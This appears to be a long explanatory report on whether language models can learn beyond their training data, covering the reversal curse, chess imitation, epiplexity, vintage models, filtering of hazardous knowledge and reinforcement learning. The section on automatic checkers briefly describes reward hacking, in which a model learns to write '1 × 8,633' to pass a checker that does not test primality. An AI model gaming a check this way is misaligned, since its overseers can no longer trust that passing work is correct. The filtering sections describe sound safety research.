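A model can also extend a rule to new cases without learning when it applies. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests whether a model that predicts that aeroplanes are fast predicts the same of red aeroplanes, which it may never have read about. Success on this test rose from 71.4% for a model with 14 million parameters to 95.5% for one with 6.9 billion. But a model should also give "fast" a higher probability for aeroplanes with strong engines than for aeroplanes in general. On that test the smallest model scored 81.9%, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 49.7%, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the general statement so firmly that helpful context adds nothing. When they trained a small model on invented categories, repeating the rule word for word made the model less flexible, while mixing examples, exceptions and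 explanations made it more flexible.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Some facts that no single document states follow from many documents taken together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out such a fact during training, without being shown the evidence together in a prompt. They invented labels such as "City 50337" for five real cities and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, giving its distance and direction from known places. For Paris, one statement gave the distance from Sydney as about 16,900 km. All the known places were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

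A place's distance from one city only puts it somewhere on a circle, but its distances from several cities determine where it is. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training example had asked it to name a city, and none had mentioned food.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities that GPT-3.5 models gave after training identified the right coin in 22 of 24 cases, and those from GPT-4 models did so in all eight. Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down the function, even an unusual one such as *x* + 883, and compute its inverse.

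The models did worse when they saw up to 200 of the same examples in a prompt, and couldn't reason in writing, than when they were trained on them. So they had probably combined the evidence during training.

Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether deleting dangerous knowledge from a corpus would prevent a model from learning it, since clues might remain in harmless documents. Their results show that a model can infer a deleted fact from such clues, but their conditions were favourable. Each training set consisted almost entirely of relevant hints, whereas in a web corpus the hints would be scattered among billions of other pages. The models also failed on many of the more complex functions, and the researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the harder inferences that real hazards would require. GPT-4 did consistently better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old.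 *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, although their training data contained no description of it. Leaving a whole subject or era out of the training data is a harder test.

### Why a model may know a fact in only one direction

Models that can place a hidden city on the map have failed at a seemingly far easier inference, reversing a stated fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked about the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked about the name. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, and neither did including other facts stated in both orders.

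GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This experiment is less conclusive because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and post-training may have made the model less likely to discuss private individuals.

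The failure comes from how pretraining stores arbitrary facts, not from an inability to reason, since a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can easily conclude that B is A. A training sentence that begins with the composition teaches the model to predict the composer's name from the composition, but not the composition from the name. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their models could invert functions because pretraining had already taught them how to invert simple ones. There is no comparable general method for getting from the composer "Uriah Hawthorne" to the composition "Abyssal Melodies".

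Developers can reduce the problem by changing the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and with its word order reversed, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The problem is also smaller in models that learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that such training leads a model to store a fact once in a form that works in both directions. The model seems to store the two directions separately, and it learns each one only if training makes it predict that end of the fact.

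Current models can get around this problem in ways that GPT-4 could not in 2023. They can search the web, or use their written reasoning to list famous actors, recall each one's mother and look for a match. The second method works only if the model thinks of the right person, so it is more likely to work for Tom Cruise than for a local councillor. Well-known facts also tend to appear in both orders somewhere in a large corpus, so the reversal curse mostly affects obscure facts.

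### Playing better chess than the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a program trained to imitate weak chess players can play better than all of them after a small change in how it picks its moves.

Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players perfectly learns these probabilities. If it picks moves at random according to them, it finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always picks the most probable move, it finds the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves and no single mistake is as common as the best move.

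A setting called temperature moves a model between these two ways of playing. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the best move's probability stays at 40%. At 0.5 it rises to 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or 73%, and near zero it approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an exact imitator at a temperature of 1 can never outperform the best player it learned from.

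To test the idea, they trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board and weren't given the rules. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

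Low temperature helped mainly by preventing blunders in a few decisive positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, the share of moves that matched a strong engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The researchers think the third model gained nothing because better players' moves vary less, so fewer of their errors cancel out. If most players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most probable move, and a low temperature makes the model play it every time.

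This disproves the strict version of the claim that an imitator can't do better than its best example, but it doesn't show that imitation has no limit. Zhang and colleagues say that their method only removes errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. The method would help a model answer medical questions on which doctors make different mistakes, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the whole profession shares.

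### Can a model get out more than was put in?

The most general argument that data limits a model comes from information theory. Let W be something about the world, X a corpus, and Y anything a computer produces from that corpus alone, such as a trained model or a set of synthetic documents. The *data-processing inequality* states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I(X; W) is the mutual information, or how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about W. No amount of processing can raise it. For an arbitrary fact this settles the matter. A stranger's birthday carries about 8.5 bits of uncertainty, since there are 365 possible dates and 2^8.5 is roughly 365. If nothing in the corpus bears on it, those 8.5 bits remain after any amount of training, rewriting or reasoning.

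But the inequality treats everything that the data implies as already known. Suppose a web page says that 8,633 is the product of two prime numbers. In the sense of information theory, the page also contains the two primes, 89 and 97, because the product determines them. A reader still has to compute them, and for primes with hundreds of digits that may be beyond any computer. The inequality doesn't account for the amount of computation needed, which often determines whether a reader can use a conclusion.

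Even on a small problem, a language model may have all the information it needs in the prompt but still have to work through it to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

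Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes computing power into account. For a given dataset and computing budget, they look for the program that minimises

length of the program + bits needed to describe the data with the program's help.

The program must also run within the budget. The program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with that budget can extract. The remaining bits look random to such a learner. Epiplexity can increase when a computer transforms data, unlike the quantities in the data-processing inequality.

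The researchers demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule repeatedly updates every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours', and language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from a rule that produces simple repeating patterns, and learned nothing from one that produces apparent chaos. They kept improving on a third, rule 54, as they learned about patterns that travel along the row and collide. All three rules are equally short and take equally little work to apply, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. In a related experiment, models with enough computing power to work through the updates one at a time no longer needed that knowledge of patterns, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly.

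Predicting a text can require reasoning that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name in the last chapter has to work out the murderer from the clues. The team built a simple version with random sequences of eight symbols. They gave the model some of the probabilities of one symbol following another and withheld others. The model learned to estimate the withheld probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the sequences never did.

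The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games that listed the moves and then the final position, and another on the same games with the position first. The second task is harder because the model has to work out how the position came about. After further training, the position-first model was much better than the other at judging which side stood to win, and about equally good at chess puzzles. The researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task.

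The argument that a model can't produce more than was put into it therefore rules out much less than it seems. A new mathematical proof adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, because the theorem already followed from the axioms. Yet mathematicians may have looked for that proof for a century, and AI systems now find such proofs. The method for making limestone-based bricks that was lost when its last artisan died is a harder case. A model that has learned enough chemistry might work out several recipes that ought to produce a sound brick, but somebody would still have to try them, and no amount of computing would reveal which one the artisan had used.

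## What happens when a whole subject is left out of the training data?

The brickmaker's recipe is a single missing fact, but researchers have also trained models on data that lacks an entire era or branch of science, to see what the models can't do. They have to train these models from scratch because a model can't reliably ignore what it has already learned. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that a modern model told to answer as if it were living in the past may still draw on later knowledge. Some of these researchers want to know how far a model can generalise beyond its data, while others want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download.

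### Models trained only on old text

A *vintage language model* learns only from text published before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They used the same design and amount of computing power to train a "modern twin" on web pages from the FineWeb corpus.

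The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects in old publications and from errors in the scanned text. Older programs for turning images of pages into text make many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on text like this learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. So when talkie does badly on a test, the cause may be scanning errors rather than the limits of what people knew in 1930.

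The wording of modern tests also puts vintage models at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a smaller vintage model, on 54 billion tokens. They compared several models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene and guessing would score 25%. They kept only scenes that could have happened before 1800, such as cooking and fishing. They then had another model rewrite some of these in older prose, so "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

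| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Everyday scenes, modern wording | Everyday scenes, older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Talkie scores far below Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025, when the scenes are in modern wording, but nearly catches up when they are rewritten in older prose. The rewriting may have made some scenes harder to follow for reasons unrelated to their period, but the vintage models' scores didn't fall. Much of talkie's apparent weakness in common sense is therefore unfamiliarity with modern writing. It still needs more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B to get that close.

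### Learning to program from a few examples

Nothing published before 1931 mentions Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of vintage and modern models of various sizes a standard set of short Python problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if any attempt succeeded. This scoring is generous, since a model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of getting credit for it.

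Even so, the vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, whose training data included code. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the matching decoder. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus.

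Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. That is plausible because people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, and only the notation was new. But with 100 attempts, a model that copies an example and varies it a little will sometimes be right by luck. The vintage models' success rate rose slowly but steadily with the computing power used to train them, and this trend is better evidence than any one program. Levine and colleagues say the rate still has a long way to go before it is notable.

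### Leaks from the future

Levine and colleagues tried to filter out everything written after 1930, but some of it got through. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name the American president in 1936 and list laws from the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such information can come from a modern introduction to an old book, or from a document catalogued with the wrong date.

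Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 and kept going. The library's catalogue listed each journal under the year it started, so later volumes passed the filter.

The leaks are small. When Luo and colleagues asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events after 1930, its answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of them. But its answers showed knowledge of only 53.3% of 719 earlier events, and also gave the right year for 34.5%. So if a vintage model can't describe a later event, that is weak evidence that the event is missing from its data, because the model also fails on many earlier events that its data probably covers.

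### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of whether a model can go beyond its data. The test is to train a model only on text available up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Zahavy (2026), a colleague of Hassabis, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models could not. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, which a plumber's work can illustrate. A plumber who knows that trapped air keeps the top of a radiator cold, and that a certain radiator contains air, can *deduce* that its top will be cold. A plumber who has found air in fifty radiators with cold tops can conclude by *induction* that air causes the problem. A plumber who notices a cold top and guesses that there is air inside is using *abduction*,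 which is reasoning from a surprising observation to a possible explanation. In science, the explanation may be a rule that nobody has thought of before.

Zahavy thinks models are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither would have been enough for general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the measurements so well that a program looking for patterns in the data would have had almost no error to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet.

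Einstein began by imagining that someone falling from a roof would not feel any gravity, and that someone in a box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks a language model can't make this leap because it has no physical sensations to draw on, and proposes training AI systems in simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results.

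Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. It might also find the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann reject a nearly correct version in 1913, which delayed them by two years. It could even notice that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly across empty space, clashed with the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. That clash was a large part of Einstein's motive, and anyone could read about it.

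The claim about missing error is weaker for language models than for programs that fit equations to measurements. Pretraining reduces a model's error in predicting text, and physicists' published arguments about light and motion would have been hard to predict without some grasp of the problem. Zahavy also doesn't report an experiment in which a model had Einstein's sources and failed. The argument depends on whether people need bodily experience to form ideas like the equivalence principle or descriptions of falling are enough. One historical case can't settle that, particularly when it rests partly on Einstein's own account of thinking without words.

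A 1911 cutoff would also be too late to test the leap that Zahavy considers most important, the idea behind the equivalence principle. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and published it before the end of 1911, so a model trained on the right German journals could have learned it from them. The model would still have to find the equations, but Zahavy thinks a model could do that part. A test of the leap would need a corpus that ends before 1907.

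### Why old corpora can't settle the question

Michael Hla has already tried something similar with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla prompted it with questions about relativity and quantum physics. Some answers looked like successes, but Hla doubted that they were.

Other results support that caution. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the version of GPT-1900 without post-training scored 23.9% on the harder half of a school science test, about what guessing would score. A model that can't answer these questions probably didn't work out modern physics. GPT-1900's post-training also used answers that a modern language model had written freely. These answers could have passed on modern ideas or phrasing.

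Larger vintage models don't solve the problem yet. Hassabis's test can't be run on talkie, because its corpus runs to 1930 and people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models. Others are smaller, such as the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion parameters, cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and a corpus of 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026).

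TypewriterLM's cutoff of 1913 is closer to the right date, but its corpus is unsuitable for the test. The corpus contains less than half a percent as much text as Motif 3's training set. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of it, although its library books also cover science. It also leaves out works in other languages, including German, in which Einstein wrote. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, which they think would be enough to match the original ChatGPT. A corpus ending in 1911 would be smaller, and no more text from that period can be written.

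If a vintage model of that size failed the test, we would learn little about today's models, which are far more capable. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. If the model passed, researchers would have to rule out a leak, because one misdated physics textbook in the training data might explain the result. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as vintage models grow.

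### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers can avoid the problem of small old corpora by removing one subject from modern data. They can then compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the full data, since the two differ in little else. Some companies already filter their data by subject. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data of a model it released for download. Outsiders usually can't tell which gaps in a commercial model are deliberate.

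Researchers at Anthropic tried removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document, dropped those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was

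(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's knowledge of the subject. The model's scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. These results are only modest evidence that filtering works, because even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered documents about hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with the subject. This removed 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining and 9.36% of those used in a later stage. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also removed many harmless documents.

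O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice biology test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of law, history, physical common sense and reading comprehension.

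### How thoroughly a subject can disappear

A model can learn a subject from passing mentions in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. To see how much such fragments matter, they removed medical content from a corpus token by token while trying to keep the biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

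The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering lowered its biology scores slightly and left its scores in other subjects about the same. When asked about bone cysts, one of the filtered models answered that they "are a type of bacteria".

When Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Much of the difference presumably comes from medical phrases in documents that weren't mainly about medicine. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the missing subject by reasoning from the rest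 of the corpus.

The filtered models could still tell medical words from other words nearly as well as the unfiltered one. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions, the one trained with medical tokens removed learned to do so better than the unfiltered model, and it declined few other questions. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that these models had learned to separate what they had been trained on from what they hadn't, which is enough for declining medical questions.

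A newer method makes a subject removable after training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the company's work with the research firm AE Studio on a model that has an extra group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives the technical details. When the training program reaches a document about virology, it changes only the virology group. Deleting that group afterwards removes the subject from the model.

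The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each group can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance held up. The team measured how well the models predict text rather than what they can do with it. It also warns that some abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate.

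These results are fairly strong evidence that specialist knowledge depends on specialist text, at least in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data may have inferred a little from hints in other documents, as Treutlein and colleagues feared, but not enough to score above chance on the most demanding tests. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as today's leading ones, which are better at such inference.

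Filtering training data is less effective at controlling how a model behaves than at limiting what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments that removed abusive text and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. If that is right, developers can't make a model well behaved just by leaving out examples of bad behaviour.

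### Putting the missing knowledge back

Developers or users can restore a missing subject by training the model further on relevant text or by putting the text in its prompt. Further training works slowly. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models had still not fully regained the removed knowledge after training on about 300 million tokens on the subject, far more than it took to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford got similar results for medicine, but found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining.

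Filtered models can use information about the missing subject as soon as it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The team had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the result shows that the models could still understand a scientific passage, but not that they could use it to plan an experiment. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien later warned that companies treat filtering as a more robust safeguard than it is, and that even aggressive filtering won't hold up as models become more capable.

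Context helped talkie, which had to learn Python from a few examples, and the models trained without medicine much less. Rathi and Radford report that when a question contained medical words, those models repeated them but almost always used them wrongly. The difference is most likely due to how much of the surrounding subject each model had learned. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology, so a summary of a paper filled a narrow gap. Nothing in talkie's training data was about computers, and a few example programs can't replace the explanations, exercises and corrections that people and models usually learn programming from. But the models also differed in size and the tasks in difficulty, and talkie's improvement with scale suggests that a larger vintage model would learn more from the same examples.

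## Can training on feedback take a model beyond human text?

People learning to program write programs and find out whether they work. A model can't do this in pretraining, because it only predicts existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored attempts, so it could in principle surpass the best text in its corpus. Language models have now done this in mathematics. In other fields, how far this training can take a model depends on how often its attempts succeed and how well someone can score them.

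### One round with an automatic checker

Take the problem of finding the two primes whose product is 8,633. A checker for it needs only a few lines of code, which multiply the two numbers in the answer and test whether both are prime. One round of training, in a simplified form of a common method called GRPO, goes like this:

1. The model writes eight separate attempts. They differ because the program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
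2. The checker scores them. Suppose two attempts arrive at 89 × 97 and score 1, while the other six score 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each. The two successes now have 0.75 and the six failures have −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

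The program does this for many problems at once, then repeats the process with the adjusted model. The method is crude because a successful attempt may include a pointless detour, which also becomes more probable. Over many attempts this effect mostly cancels out, because the same detours also appear in failed attempts.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In the simplest case, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This product is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.0001 when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

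The result also depends on the checker. If it multiplied the numbers but didn't test whether they were prime, "1 × 8,633" would get full marks, and the model would learn to write that. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### How AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known program to have become highly skilled without human examples. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned by imitating human games of Go. AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of Go, chess or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and learned only by playing against itself.

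AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program uses the network to explore hundreds of possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would select without searching. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the result of the game, which improves later searches.

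AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The whole training run covered 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

This worked because the rules of chess are exact, so a computer can play out any game without a physical board or an outside opponent and determine the winner with certainty. Self-play also avoids the problem of every attempt failing, because one of two equal players often wins, even if both move at random. The learner therefore gets useful scores from the start, and its opponent improves at the same pace.

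Writing a proof is different, because a model with random parameters would almost certainly never produce a correct one. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token proof is one in 10⁵⁰⁰, and the odds would still be negligible if trillions of other proofs were acceptable. Developers therefore start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which is much more likely to make sensible attempts. Human text still matters in this kind of training because it largely determines which problems a model can begin to learn from.

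### How likely must a good answer be?

Response coverage is the amount of probability that a model already gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of it:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) ÷ π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

- *x* is a prompt, and *y* is a complete answer drawn from π.
- π gives the probability of each answer according to a reference, such as the training data or an expert at the task.
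- π̂ gives the probability of each answer according to the model.
- N is the number of attempts that the model may make.

Cov_N is the share of the reference's answers that are at least N times less likely to come from the model than from the reference. Despite its name, a low value is good. Suppose the reference is an expert who uses a certain proof half the time, and the model writes that proof once in 2,000 attempts. The model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it, so the proof counts as missed when N is 100 but not when N is 10,000.

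Chen and colleagues prove that if a model makes roughly N attempts and a checker picks the best, the model's success rate falls short of the expert's by about Cov_N. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning. Researchers think it also needs some form of coverage, but they understand this connection less well.

Coverage matters because, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

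| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | about 690,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000001% | about 690 billion |

A developer can have a model attempt an important problem 10,000 times. But if the model succeeds only once in a trillion attempts, all 10,000 will almost certainly fail, and it will have no success to learn from.

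Lower pretraining error doesn't always mean better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a puzzle about networks of points and lines, the error kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. The error is an average over all answers, whereas coverage depends on how many good answers the model gives extremely low probability. The researchers also show that pretraining can produce good coverage faster than it reduces the error, especially for long answers, where small errors in each token add up.

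A model can have good average coverage and still miss rare answers. Suppose one answer in a million in the data is of a certain kind, and a simple model learns from 100,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the model never sees that kind of answer and so gives it a probability of zero. Cov_N is then one in a million, which is excellent, but someone who needs that kind of answer won't get it however many times the model tries. Chen and colleagues assume that the training data contains good answers to the task reasonably often.

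Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve a harder one. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right one time in ten, it will complete the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If it first trains on shorter problems until it gets each step right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. It will then regularly receive positive feedback on the long proof, which it would almost never have received without the earlier training.

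### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether training on feedback gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large *k* comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

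The table shows how the two can move in opposite directions. It gives an invented model's success rates on two problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

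In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they started from when both had one attempt or a few at each problem. When both had up to hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models favour lines of reasoning that the pretrained models could already produce.

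With many attempts, though, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. In a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found that most were soundly reasoned, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result.

Researchers at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025), which used longer and more varied training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the starting model at large values of *k* on many tasks, including some puzzles that the starting model never solved. It gained least where the starting model was already strong, including in much of the mathematics. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' finding holds only for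 some tasks and lengths of training.

A cleaner test controls what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one operation to the result of another. The model learned to combine operations in pairs it hadn't practised, and in longer chains than it had trained on. Training it to predict the text of correct solutions didn't produce the same generalisation.

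Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an ability. A model that becomes more reliable at each of ten steps has only improved at what it could already do, but it can now finish a proof that it would almost never have finished before. These experiments all used small models, and a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts can't distinguish an ability that a model lacks from one that appears once in a million attempts. Whether models can go beyond human knowledge is easier to settle, because one can check whether they have solved problems that nobody had solved before.

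### The proofs and algorithms of 2026

At the start of 2026, the evidence was modest. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had kept the solutions unpublished. OpenAI first claimed six correct solutions, but some of its prompts included strong hints. In one, OpenAI told the model which kind of argument to try and warned that the setup would need hard thought.

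In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had written the full result in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step.

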